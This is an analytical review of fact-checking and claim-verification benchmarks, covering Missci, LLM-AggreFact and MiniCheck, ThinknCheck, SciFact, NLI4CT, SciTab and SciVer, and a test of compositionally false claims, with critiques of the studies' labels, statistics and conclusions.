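| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 38.6% |

Every claim in the test is false or misleading, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding true claims. Their results show how much this matters, because all three models did better when they had no study to check. The models may have memorized Health Feedback's reviews, or may simply tend to answer "incorrect" to bold health claims.

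The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. With the full study and a short prompt, GPT-5 called 33% of the claims "incorrect", answered "not enough information" for 47%, and accepted 21%. With the detailed prompt, these shares were 75%, 10%, and 16%. Most of the increase in "incorrect" answers therefore came from claims that GPT-5 had already declined to accept. "Not enough information" is a defensible answer to the hydroxychloroquine claim, so counting it as a failure overstates how often the models accept false claims.

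To compare the models' reasoning with the expert's, the researchers took one explanation for each claim that a model had rejected. GPT-5 divided each explanation and the expert's review into lines of reasoning, each built around one fallacy. A model's line matches the expert's if it names the same fallacy and describes the study and the error in roughly equivalent terms, as judged by three language models.

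| | Lines of reasoning | Match the expert | Match or pass as valid alternatives | Claims with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 81.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 127 | 10.2% | 80.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 86.9% | 8.3% |

The last column gives shares of all 84 claims, so the many claims that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reject also lower its share. Of the claims each model did reject, roughly 40% had a match for GPT-5 and 20% for the other two.

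The researchers accepted a line of reasoning that differed from the expert's as a valid alternative if the study supported its content and three language models judged it relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified only a hasty generalisation. The model identified both that and a fallacy of exclusion, and the researchers accepted the addition. Between 6% and 9% of each model's lines failed because they included something the study did not support. Most of the others that failed did not fully justify the verdict.

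The difference between the low matching rates and the high acceptance rates is probably exaggerated. A match requires the same fallacy label, and Missci's annotators often disagreed about labels themselves. Acceptance depends heavily on a second check by a researcher who knew which model had written each line. For Qwen3 32B, this check raised the share of lines that differed from the expert's but had support in the study from 50% to 81%. The three models under test also served as the judges.

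The researchers tested the models on ten newer claims, from 2025 and 2026, to see whether the models had been relying on memory. The models rejected 70% to 80% of them, and 65% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched the expert's, far more than in the main test. GPT-5 should have matched the expert less often on newer claims if it had been repeating reviews it remembered, but ten claims are too few to rule out memory.

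## What reasoning the benchmarks call for: a study of 24,000 reasoning traces

So far, the evidence about how much reasoning a benchmark requires has come from how it was built and from small samples of its claims. Rao and Callison-Burch tried to measure this on a much larger scale by having a language model write out its reasoning for about 30,000 claims and studying the kinds of reasoning it used. They concluded that high scores mainly reflect entailment and retrieval, which here means finding the relevant passage in a document.

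### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

The claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools existing datasets about whether a document supports a claim. Language models wrote most of the claims while summarising documents or answering questions, and people labelled each one as supported or unsupported. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, merges "refuted" with "not enough information" because contradictions are rare in the benchmark. It also assumes that a single document is enough to check each claim, and finds no need to combine documents in any of the datasets.

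MiniCheck is also the name of a family of small verification models. For part of their training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences combined. Removing one of the two sentences produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The best of the original models has 770 million parameters. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the benchmark, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and cost less than a four-hundredth as much. A later model, MiniCheck-7B, has seven billion parameters and reached 77.4%.

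LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* lists 11 datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch count nine, probably because two pairs of datasets share a name. The ten original datasets have 15,080 development examples in total, and Rao and Callison-Burch used 30,400. The eleventh, RAGTruth, therefore seems to supply about half of the examples they used. It consists of text that six language models produced when answering questions, summarising news or turning data into prose.

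### Six patterns

GPT-4o-mini read each document and claim, wrote its reasoning and answered yes or no. Rao and Callison-Burch kept the 24,100 examples for which its answer matched the label, and checked 100 of these reasoning traces by hand. Annotators then read 1,000 traces, drawn from all the datasets, and noted the main strategy in each. They arrived at six patterns:

| Pattern | Claim | What the trace points to |
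|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence matching | Cleaning is essential before a certain medical examination | A sentence that states the claim word for word |
| Nuance and implication | Reviewers praise a restaurant's fresh, high-quality ingredients | A review that calls the shrimp something "you could really sink your teeth into" |
| Absence of evidence | A star's mass and energy determine its temperature | Nothing, because the document covers only how to measure the temperature |
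| Synthesis | Customer reviews describe a restaurant's food as subpar | Several separate complaints about the food |
| Mismatch of scope | Thermodynamics provides the laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium | A passage that covers only energy conservation |
| Step-by-step verification | A recipe step returns beef to the pan with three other ingredients | Instructions that mention each ingredient |

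The boundaries between these patterns are blurred. Checking the recipe takes four direct matches, and it is hard to see why it belongs in a different category from any other four-part claim. The shrimp example is also a weak case of implication, since the review suggests a good texture but doesn't mention freshness. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the coding was subjective and report no figure for agreement between annotators.

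None of the six patterns is numerical reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch nevertheless conclude that the benchmark contains too little of it, mainly because two small models did little better than guessing on a separate arithmetic test. That result suggests that training on such data doesn't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how many claims require arithmetic.

### How common is direct matching?

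Direct evidence matching is by far the most common pattern in their chart, with 27,988 cases, which is more than the total of 24,100 traces. Some traces may have been counted more than once, for example if they quoted two passages, or the chart may include examples that the researchers had discarded. The researchers don't explain this, or how they extended the labels from 1,000 traces to the full set. So we can't tell from the chart what share of claims needs only direct matching.

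The reasoning differs a lot between datasets. Synthesis appears in roughly half of the traces for AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and absence of evidence in under 1%. For FactCheck-GPT, a set of facts taken from chatbot answers, absence of evidence appears in over 70% of traces. Step-by-step verification is rare in every dataset. It is most common in RAGTruth, where about 0.9% of traces use it.

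Much of this variation probably comes from the form of the claims and the share that are unsupported. In the version of the benchmark that *MiniCheck* describes, claims in AggreFact-CNN's development set average 56 words, so they often contain several facts from different parts of an article. Only 13% of these claims are unsupported. FactCheck-GPT's claims average 14 words, because people had already split the answers into single facts, and 83% are unsupported. When a model rejects a claim, it often notes in its trace that the evidence is missing, so a dataset of mostly unsupported claims will produce many such traces.

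The same effect may inflate the overall share of direct matching, because most of the claims appear to be supported and the natural way to justify accepting a claim is to point to the passage that supports it. *ThinknCheck*, a companion paper (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026), used the 24,100 traces to train a small verifier. One experiment weighted the two verdicts by 0.6356 and 2.3435 to compensate for their unequal numbers. These are the standard weights for data in which about 79% of the claims are supported.

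Rao and Callison-Burch also mention a strong correlation between benchmark scores and the amount of direct matching, but they give neither a coefficient nor the underlying data, so the claim does not strengthen the argument.

### The examples they discarded

Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, about 21% of the total. This could bias the study, because a model is most likely to get claims wrong when they need difficult reasoning.

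But a disagreement can also mean that the label is wrong. To make *CoverBench* difficult, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) looked for claims that models got wrong *without* seeing the evidence, and for claims on which models disagreed with each other. Neither method favours wrong labels, whereas selecting claims that models got wrong even with the evidence would have produced an unusually large share of mislabelled claims along with the hard ones.

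Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, measured how often the label is at fault. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, another pooled benchmark, and reviewed every case in which a group of language models disagreed with the label:

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
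| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between 28% and 62% of the disagreements were therefore labelling errors. If LLM-AggreFact is similar, a large share of the 6,300 discarded examples were mislabelled, and dropping those improved the sample. The other discarded examples probably include many of the hardest claims.

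Even so, the filter alone can't have created a large majority. If direct matching were enough for 80% of the examples that Rao and Callison-Burch kept and for none of those they dropped, it would still be enough for 63% of the whole set. The lack of a percentage is a bigger problem than the dropped examples.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous claims

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in LLM-AggreFact. They sampled 1,749 examples from its 11 datasets and three others, including SciFact. Four language models assessed each example. If a model disagreed with the label and three automatic judges approved of its reasoning, two people examined the example.

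Seo and colleagues examined 344 cases. The label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the whole sample), the example was ambiguous in 159 (9.1%), and the model was wrong in only 68. They stress that these rates don't apply to the original datasets, because they had already removed many statements that seemed impossible to check. For example, a statement beginning with "this" can be meaningless by itself. Their filter was deliberately strict, and in a test it rejected 85 of 100 statements from RAGTruth and 24 of 100 from SciFact. The RAGTruth result is worrying for the study of 24,000 traces, which seems to draw half of them from that dataset, although many of the rejected statements were probably usable.

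Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of models. MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth out of nine. On the ambiguous examples alone, OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 out of 100, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that an example entered this set only if at least one strong model had disagreed with its label, so other strong models were likely to disagree too.

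Some of what is classed as ambiguity would be a normal part of checking scientific claims. A fifth of the ambiguous examples need knowledge that isn't in the document, such as that H₂O is water. A reader of SciFact needs the same kind of knowledge to recognise *Drosophila* as a fruit fly. Removing ambiguous examples makes a benchmark's labels more reliable, but it also removes some claims that can't be checked just by matching them against the document.

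### What a written justification can show

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's boiling-point example, their small verifier reaches the right verdict, but its trace equates 100°C with 100°F, then gives the right conversion two sentences later.

This matters less if the question is what a benchmark requires. If a trace quotes one passage and that passage justifies the verdict, then finding and reading it was enough to check the claim, whatever happened inside the model.

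A trace can leave out steps. For SciFact's claim about rapamycin and fruit flies, a model could write only that the evidence matches. An annotator might label this as direct matching, although the match depends on knowledge of biology. The prompt published in *ThinknCheck* specified a "clear, but short description" of the reasoning, which would have encouraged leaving out steps.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, used a different method and found more complexity. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a network of facts, each linking two things, and then counted how many connected facts a claim draws on. For example, the claim that a drug's maker is based in Denmark draws on two, one linking the drug to its maker and one linking the maker to Denmark. They applied this to supported claims from RAGTruth:

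| Connected facts | Data to text | Summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| 3 or more | 25.2% | 20.6% | 16.1% |

In the dataset that seems to dominate the trace study, about half or more of the claims draw on at least two connected facts. But a single sentence can state both facts, about a drug for example, and a reader would then need only that sentence. Counting facts therefore overstates how much reasoning a claim needs, while short traces probably understate it.

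Direct matching also doesn't require the same wording. Rao and Callison-Burch include paraphrases in their definition, although elsewhere they call the pattern "surface matching". When Seo and colleagues removed statements that closely copied their documents, they lost only about 3% of their examples. Paraphrases can also be difficult. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic checkers on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased statements and those that draw on distant parts of a document.

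The traces are evidence that many of the claims GPT-4o-mini gets right can be justified by pointing to a passage that says much the same thing. This is a narrower point than the conclusion about "retrieval plus entailment", which is less damaging than it sounds because entailment can itself take several steps of reasoning.

### Different errors in different fields

In the second part of the study, Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors of a verifier with one billion parameters, which they had trained on the traces. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, SciFact and an arithmetic set.

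On SciFact, 41.4% of the model's errors were overcaution, where it rejected a claim because the document didn't state every part explicitly. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Another 32.8% involved negation or time, which fits how SciFact's experts wrote false claims, usually by reversing the direction of a finding. On the arithmetic set, 43.2% of errors were wrong calculations, 25.0% were overcaution and 22.7% were failures to combine information.

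On LLM-AggreFact, the most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. The rate was 5.3% of all examples, counting those the verifier got right, so it can't be compared with the percentages above, which are shares of errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that no single remedy will work everywhere, and recommend reporting scores separately for each field. That is sensible, but the errors of such a small model are better evidence of its weaknesses than of what the benchmarks require. They acknowledge that a larger model might make different mistakes. Overcaution also depends on the labelling standard. A verifier trained mostly on statements from chatbots and news summaries has had little chance to learn how much background knowledge SciFact's annotators assumed.

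### Training a small model to reason first

*ThinknCheck* describes what appears to be the same verifier, under the name ThinknCheck, and compares it with a version trained to answer without reasoning. A third version, ThinknCheck-Science, had extra training on 614 examples from SciFact and 398 from GSMClaims, the arithmetic set. The scores are balanced accuracy, or plain accuracy for GSMClaims, which has equal numbers of true and false claims:

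| | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| ThinknCheck without reasoning | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |

Rao and colleagues attribute ThinknCheck's 14.7-point lead over MiniCheck-7B on SciFact to reasoning, but the two lower SciFact scores make this hard to accept. MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0, exactly what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The version of ThinknCheck without reasoning scored 21.7, so reversing all its answers would have given 78.3. A fault in the test, such as answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise, is a more likely cause than such consistent misreading.

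Seo and colleagues measured a much higher macro-F1 for MiniCheck-7B on SciFact, 89.8 on 89 claims, also with two verdicts. The baseline for the 14.7-point gain is therefore almost certainly too low. ThinknCheck's own score isn't high either. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 85.6 on SciFact with all three verdicts and no special training.

Models trained on SciFact in that study did slightly better, up to 88.4. The gain came from "not enough information", where all of them had a suspiciously perfect F1 of 100, while GPT-4o had 82.3. They did worse than GPT-4o on refuted claims. Something about how the researchers assembled the "not enough information" examples probably revealed the verdict, and the study's subtitle mentions "Structural Dataset Shortcuts".

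The reported benefit of reasoning on LLM-AggreFact, about 20 points, also looks too large. The version without reasoning scored only 57.5, even though it was trained on the benchmark's development data. One of the original MiniCheck models, with about a third as many parameters, scored 72.6 on the earlier version of the benchmark without writing out reasoning or seeing the development data. Reasoning may well have helped ThinknCheck, but comparing it with a better-trained model that doesn't reason would probably have shown a smaller benefit.

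In another experiment, Rao and colleagues took a verifier that had already learned to reason and trained it further by rewarding correct verdicts and the right output format. Its score on the benchmark fell to 74.2. When they read its answers, they found that it often accepted claims simply because the claims reused phrases from the document. Even with this habit, the model scored only about a point below GPT-4, which scored 75.3 without training.

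GSMClaims was designed to rule out that shortcut. GPT-4o rewrote problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school mathematics questions, as documents, each paired with one true and one false claim. The benchmark has 2,634 claims in total. One true claim is that Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market. The document doesn't state this amount, but it gives the information needed to calculate it. The false claims contain numbers like those a common mistake would produce.

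ThinknCheck and MiniCheck-7B both scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. School arithmetic is easy for today's large models, so the low scores reflect a weakness of small verifiers trained on text that rarely requires arithmetic. ThinknCheck-Science scored 61.0%, but Rao and colleagues don't say whether they removed its 398 training claims from the test. If they didn't, memorising the answers to those claims could alone have raised its score to about 59%.

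### Does the conclusion hold for scientific benchmarks?

SciFact, Climate-FEVER and SciTab are not part of LLM-AggreFact, so the traces don't provide direct evidence about them. Seo and colleagues provide better evidence about SciFact. They compared models on SciFact and on two benchmarks built to require more reasoning: Hover, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and CoverBench, which draws on financial tables, contracts and other long documents.

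| Macro-F1 | SciFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with worked examples | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ordinary entailment data | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| The same, with added multi-step examples | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck-7B was about three points behind o1 on SciFact, 10 behind on Hover and 16 behind on CoverBench. Training on multi-step examples helped considerably on the two harder benchmarks but made almost no difference on SciFact. The SciFact sample is small, but these results fit the finding that nearly all of SciFact's rationales are one sentence long. Rao and Callison-Burch's conclusion is therefore probably right about SciFact, although their traces don't establish it.

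It fits SciTab badly, since checking a claim there takes nearly five steps on average. SciTab's problem is instead that its labels are often doubtful. Jacovi and colleagues planned to include it in CoverBench but dropped it after inspecting a few examples, because too many labels were wrong.

Climate-FEVER's annotators judged each sentence separately, so no verdict on a sentence can depend on combining it with another. But they often accepted sentences that only partly matched the claim, which is closer to the "nuance and implication" pattern than to direct matching. SciVer compares kinds of reasoning in a more controlled way than any of these benchmarks, and the strongest commercial model tested on it did best on claims that needed a single piece of evidence.

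A model that does well on LLM-AggreFact may still do poorly on harder scientific material. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests a system that breaks peer review comments into premises and checks them against the paper under review. The system scored 63.0 with its usual verifier and 54.0 with MiniCheck-7B, on a measure where guessing gives 50. Excluding premises that something was missing from the paper, MiniCheck-7B gave 25.5% of premises a low probability of being supported, compared with 11.2% for the usual verifier. MiniCheck-7B seems to have been overcautious here too, although the low scores show that the task is hard for both verifiers.

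## False claims whose main point is true: a test of whether models check every part

A claim can assert several things, and a model may check only the most prominent one against the evidence. Liu and colleagues, who include both researchers behind the study of 24,000 reasoning traces, published a test for this failure in April 2026. They argue that existing benchmarks can't detect it because the most prominent part of their false claims is usually false.

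Partly supported claims are common in practice. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined how well language models back up their own clinical claims with verbatim quotes. Another language model judged that the quotes fully supported between 34% and 79% of the claims that had a quote, depending on which model made the claims. For most models, nearly all the rest were partly supported.

### Two ways to check a claim

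Liu and colleagues treat a claim as a list of constraints, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each of which is one thing the claim asserts. A strict checker accepts the claim only if the evidence $E$ supports every constraint:

$$\text{accept if, for every } c_i, \text{ some } S_i \subseteq E \text{ entails } c_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of sentences, cells or data points needed to establish $c_i$. The checker rejects every other claim, so "reject" covers both "refuted" and "not enough information".

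The shortcut considers only the salient constraint, $c^*$, which is the part of the claim that the evidence speaks to most directly:

$$\text{accept if some single } e \in E \text{ entails } c^*$$

Suppose each false claim in a benchmark is a true claim whose salient constraint has been changed so that the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence is consistent, nothing in it supports $c^*$, so the shortcut rejects the false claim. The strict checker also rejects it, because $c^*$ is on its list. For a true claim, the evidence supports every constraint, including $c^*$, so both procedures accept it. They agree on every claim in the benchmark, so a model's score cannot show which procedure it uses.

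The proof is sound, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how well its assumption fits the benchmarks. It fits SciFact's reversed findings well but SciTab less well, since many refuted claims in SciTab are false because of an approximate word such as "comparable", which is seldom the most prominent part of a claim.

The procedures disagree on compositionally infeasible claims, which are false claims whose salient constraint is true and whose error lies in another part. One of the published examples concerns a trial for breast cancers that have too much of a protein called HER2:

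| Part of the claim | What the trial report states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trial is for HER2-positive invasive breast cancer | Patients must have this cancer | Supported |
| The tumour must be larger than 2 cm | The tumour must be larger than 2 cm | Supported |
| Women can enrol whatever their ethnic background | Only Japanese women can enrol | Refuted |

If the type of cancer is the salient constraint, a model using the shortcut accepts the claim after checking the first row, while the strict checker continues to the third row and rejects it. If the claim had been about HER2-negative cancer, both would have rejected it.

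The type of cancer may not be the salient part, though. Many readers would first notice the end of the claim, that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". The definition includes no measure of salience, so whether a claim belongs in the test depends on judgement.

### NLI4CT: statements about clinical trials

The breast cancer example comes from NLI4CT, which Liu and colleagues used alongside SciTab and SciVer. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,400 statements about 1,000 breast cancer trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government database. Each statement concerns one section of a trial's report: who could enrol, what treatment they received, the results, or the adverse events. About 40% of the statements compare two trials. The model must say whether the report supports or refutes the statement, with no third option.

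Four specialists wrote the statements, and one of them did most of the work. They first wrote a true statement that would take some reading to check, then rewrote it as a false one in the same style. Checking a statement often takes arithmetic or medical knowledge. For example, a reader may have to add up the cases of each kind of heart problem in one group of patients, or know that a patient who spends most of the day in bed scores too high on a disability scale to enrol. On average, a verdict depends on about eight of the 22 facts in a section, whereas one sentence is usually enough in SciFact.

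Three volunteers rechecked 100 of the statements and matched the recorded verdicts 85% of the time. The reported kappa is 0.83, but 85% agreement on an evenly split set with two verdicts would give only 0.70. The 0.83 probably measures agreement among the volunteers instead.

The wording of the statements may also hint at the verdict. A small model given only the statements got 60.6% of the verdicts right, compared with 55.0% for the same model with the trial reports. Jullien and colleagues conclude that there are few such hints, because the statement-only model's F1 of 0.63 is below the 0.66 that a model would get by accepting every statement. Accuracy is the fairer comparison here, and 60.6% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The 60.6% may be inflated, though, because they chose the best of several training checkpoints using the test set.

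*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes an earlier competition that tested for shortcuts on NLI4CT. The organisers reworded the statements and changed their numbers. For example, "14 days" became "2 weeks" in one version, which is still true, and "an entire year" in another, which is false. A system based on GPT-4 correctly changed its verdict for 95% of the statements whose meaning had changed, but kept its verdict for only 78% of those that still meant the same. A checker that compared only the duration would catch the false version, so the competition could not detect the habit that Liu and colleagues were looking for.

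### A false conclusion from true observations

To make the new false claims, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini start from a true claim and its evidence and build a graph with three layers:

1. Five *observations*, each a fact that the evidence states or shows directly.
2. Three *relations*, each combining at least two observations.
3. Three *conclusions*, each drawing on at least two relations.

GPT-5-mini then corrupted one relation or conclusion, left the observations unchanged, and wrote a claim based on the corrupted version. In an example from SciVer, a chart plots the accuracy of several object-detection models as noise increases. The true claim is that one model scores about 0.37 at noise level 3, where the baseline scores 0.22. GPT-5-mini corrupted the conclusion drawn from these scores, so the false claim is that the model keeps a similar lead at most noise levels. Both scores are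 still correct, and a reader has to compare the two curves at other noise levels to find the error.

The instructions to GPT-5-mini required that no single sentence, cell or value be enough to expose the error. The breast cancer claim breaks this rule, because the sentence limiting the trial to Japanese women is enough alone to refute it. The formal definition allows such cases, so the test mixes two skills, noticing a less prominent part of a claim and combining evidence to check it.

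The published SciTab example is more doubtful. Its table compares ways of directing a model's attention when it answers questions about pictures. The true claim is that a method called TVmax achieves the highest accuracy, and the corrupted conclusion is that TVmax versions consistently do best "across all attention settings". The researchers tried TVmax in only two of the table's three settings, and it had the highest overall score in both. A strict checker should still reject the conclusion as unproven, but on that reading nothing in the table contradicts it, and the definition of a compositionally infeasible claim requires a contradiction.

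One researcher checked all the generated claims and discarded those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. This left 203 of 242 claims for NLI4CT, 200 of 230 for SciTab and 180 of 213 for SciVer. The checker had a background in computer science and could see the graph and the intended error, which makes it easier to agree that a claim is false. Nobody else labelled the claims, so annotator agreement could not be measured. For SciVer, the researchers used only claims that need a single chart and direct reasoning, the group Wang and colleagues consider the simplest.

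### Every model did worse on the new claims

Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models on about 200 true claims, 200 ordinary false claims and the new false claims from each benchmark. These are the shares of false claims that six of the models rejected:

| Rejected (%) | NLI4CT, ordinary | NLI4CT, new | SciTab, ordinary | SciTab, new | SciVer, ordinary | SciVer, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
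| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 93.0 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 76.8 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 | 73.9 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 82.3 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.1 |

All eight models rejected fewer of the new claims on all three benchmarks, but the drop varied a lot. On SciTab, it was 15 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash and two for GPT-5.4.

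The paper gives a sampling uncertainty of three points, which is roughly one standard error for a single score. The 95% margin on a difference between two scores is wider, about five points for GPT-5.4 on SciTab and seven or eight for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The two-point drop could easily be chance, while the 15-point drop almost certainly isn't. None of GPT-5.4's three drops clearly exceeds its margin, although together they suggest a real decline of about four points.

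The drops on NLI4CT also differ between the paper's text (3.0 to 12.7 points) and its table (5.4 to 14.2).

Every commercial model rejected at least half of the compositionally infeasible claims. A model that always used salient-constraint checking, which Liu and colleagues conclude is the models' default procedure, would have accepted all of them. If a model used this shortcut on some share of these claims and handled the rest as well as it handles ordinary false claims, that share would be about 17% for Gemini 3.0 Flash on SciTab (1 − 74/89), 31% for the same model on SciVer, and 2% for GPT-5.4 on SciTab. At these rates, the shortcut is closer to an occasional lapse than a default.

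Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model, matched the prediction most closely. When set to always give its most likely answer, it rejected 86.5% of SciTab's ordinary false claims but only 27% of the new ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers let it choose more randomly, so the model may have had only a slight leaning towards acceptance, which the first setting turned into an almost uniform verdict. Larger Qwen3 models did better, but on NLI4CT the 32-billion-parameter version still rejected only 73.4% of the new false claims, compared with 93.6% of the ordinary ones.

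### Skipped parts or harder claims?

A model's score may drop because the new claims are harder, so the drop alone does not show that the model is taking a shortcut. As with SciTab's long chains of reasoning, each extra step adds another chance of a mistake, so even a model that checks every part could lose several points.

Liu and colleagues found that models, on average, accepted true compositional claims more often than ordinary true claims. This counts against difficulty as the whole explanation, because greater difficulty should have lowered accuracy on true claims too. Models seem to lean towards accepting compositional claims, whether or not they are true.

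The claims' length does not explain this tendency. When the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style, the models rejected about as many as before.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they can't find the relevant facts or can't combine them, by giving them parts of the original, uncorrupted graph. The observations alone made little difference to results on NLI4CT, improved them slightly on SciTab and worsened them on SciVer. Adding the relations improved the results. When the researchers added the conclusions too, the models rejected nearly all the new claims on NLI4CT and SciTab, but on SciVer they did no better than without a graph. The researchers infer that models have the facts but cannot make the inference that combines them.

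The first half of that inference is well supported, because giving a model the observations should have helped if it had overlooked them. The second half is weaker. GPT-5-mini made each false claim by altering one relation or conclusion, so the original usually contradicts the claim. In the breast cancer example, the original relation says that only Japanese women are eligible. A model given that relation only has to compare it with the claim, so its success is weak evidence of what had been difficult before. The published comparison also covers only false claims, so it can't rule out that the extra text made models reject more true claims too.

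In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) found a similar gap between knowing facts and combining them. They tested six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short clinical cases. In one, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the models must judge the claim that the treatment should control blood sugar and protect the kidneys. The models were right 92% of the time when asked directly about facts like the danger of that dose, but 4% of the time on cases that required them to consider drug, dose, schedule and patient together. The researchers observed that models tended to check constraints in pairs instead of all at once.

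The 4% score is based on only ten cases, all built from a template whose correct verdict is "refuted". Some of the verdicts are also debatable. For example, a dangerous dose of metformin may well lower blood sugar, so the danger doesn't refute the part of the statement about blood sugar.

Liu and colleagues also had a language model score three models' reasoning traces on NLI4CT for how thoroughly they checked each constraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest and Gemini 3.0 Flash lowest, the same order as their rejection rates on the new claims. This is weak confirmation, because under the scoring guide traces gain credit for rejecting a claim that goes beyond the evidence and lose credit for noting a gap but accepting the claim anyway. A person who scored 50 of the traces agreed only moderately with the scoring model.

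Another complication is that GPT-5-mini both wrote the claims and took the test. To see whether it did better with its own wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Flash rephrase 50 of the claims from each benchmark. GPT-5-mini rejected 82% of its own SciTab claims and 74% of the rephrased ones, but on SciVer it rejected 66% of its own and 78% of the rephrased ones. With 50 claims, these differences amount to four and six claims, so the check could easily miss a moderate bias. Rephrasing also leaves the underlying error in place, and a model might find it easier to spot the kind of error it tends to invent.

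### The cost of rejecting more

Rejection rates alone favour a suspicious model, because one that rejected everything would score 100%. The next table shows both kinds of error on SciTab and SciVer:

| Errors (%) | SciTab, true claims rejected | SciTab, new false claims accepted | SciVer, true claims rejected | SciVer, new false claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 44.1 | 12.3 |
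| GPT-5-mini | 21.0 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 26.6 |
| o4-mini | 16.0 | 23.0 | 21.1 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.0 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 39.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 10.5 | 47.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.5 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 49.3 |

GPT-5.4 accepted almost none of the new false claims on SciTab, but it also accepted only 75.5% of the true ones. Eight models were tested on three benchmarks, and in 15 of the 24 combinations the model rejected true claims more often than it accepted the new false ones. The paper is about wrong acceptance, but wrong rejection is at least as large a failure in its results. Some of those rejections may be justified, since Ho and colleagues found many faulty claims when they rechecked SciTab.

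Which error matters more depends on how many of the claims are false. In a set of 100 claims like SciTab's, with ten false in the new way, GPT-5.4 would wrongly reject about 22 true claims and accept one false one. Gemini 3.0 Flash would wrongly reject about 12 and accept two or three. An editor who has to follow up every rejection might prefer Gemini, while someone checking drug doses might prefer GPT-5.4 because it accepts fewer false claims.

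Liu and colleagues showed that instructions can move one model between these positions. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash four alternatives to the standard prompt. In two, they told the model not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing (the permissive rule). In the other two, they told it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part (the strict rule). For each rule, one of the two prompts also had the model list the parts of the claim first.

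Gemini accepted fewer false claims but also fewer true ones as its prompt became stricter. Its acceptance rates with the standard prompt fell between those with the most permissive and strictest prompts. The two rates form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its standard prompt lies on the same curve. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models are equally able and differ only in how much support they require to accept a claim.

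Their main results agree with this. On the true claims and the new false ones together, balanced accuracy is 80.0% for Gemini and 81.0% for Claude on NLI4CT, 80.5% and 82.3% on SciTab, and 68.1% and 67.9% on SciVer. But the conclusion does not extend to all models. GPT-4o-mini makes more errors of both kinds than Gemini on SciTab, and changing its threshold would not fix that.

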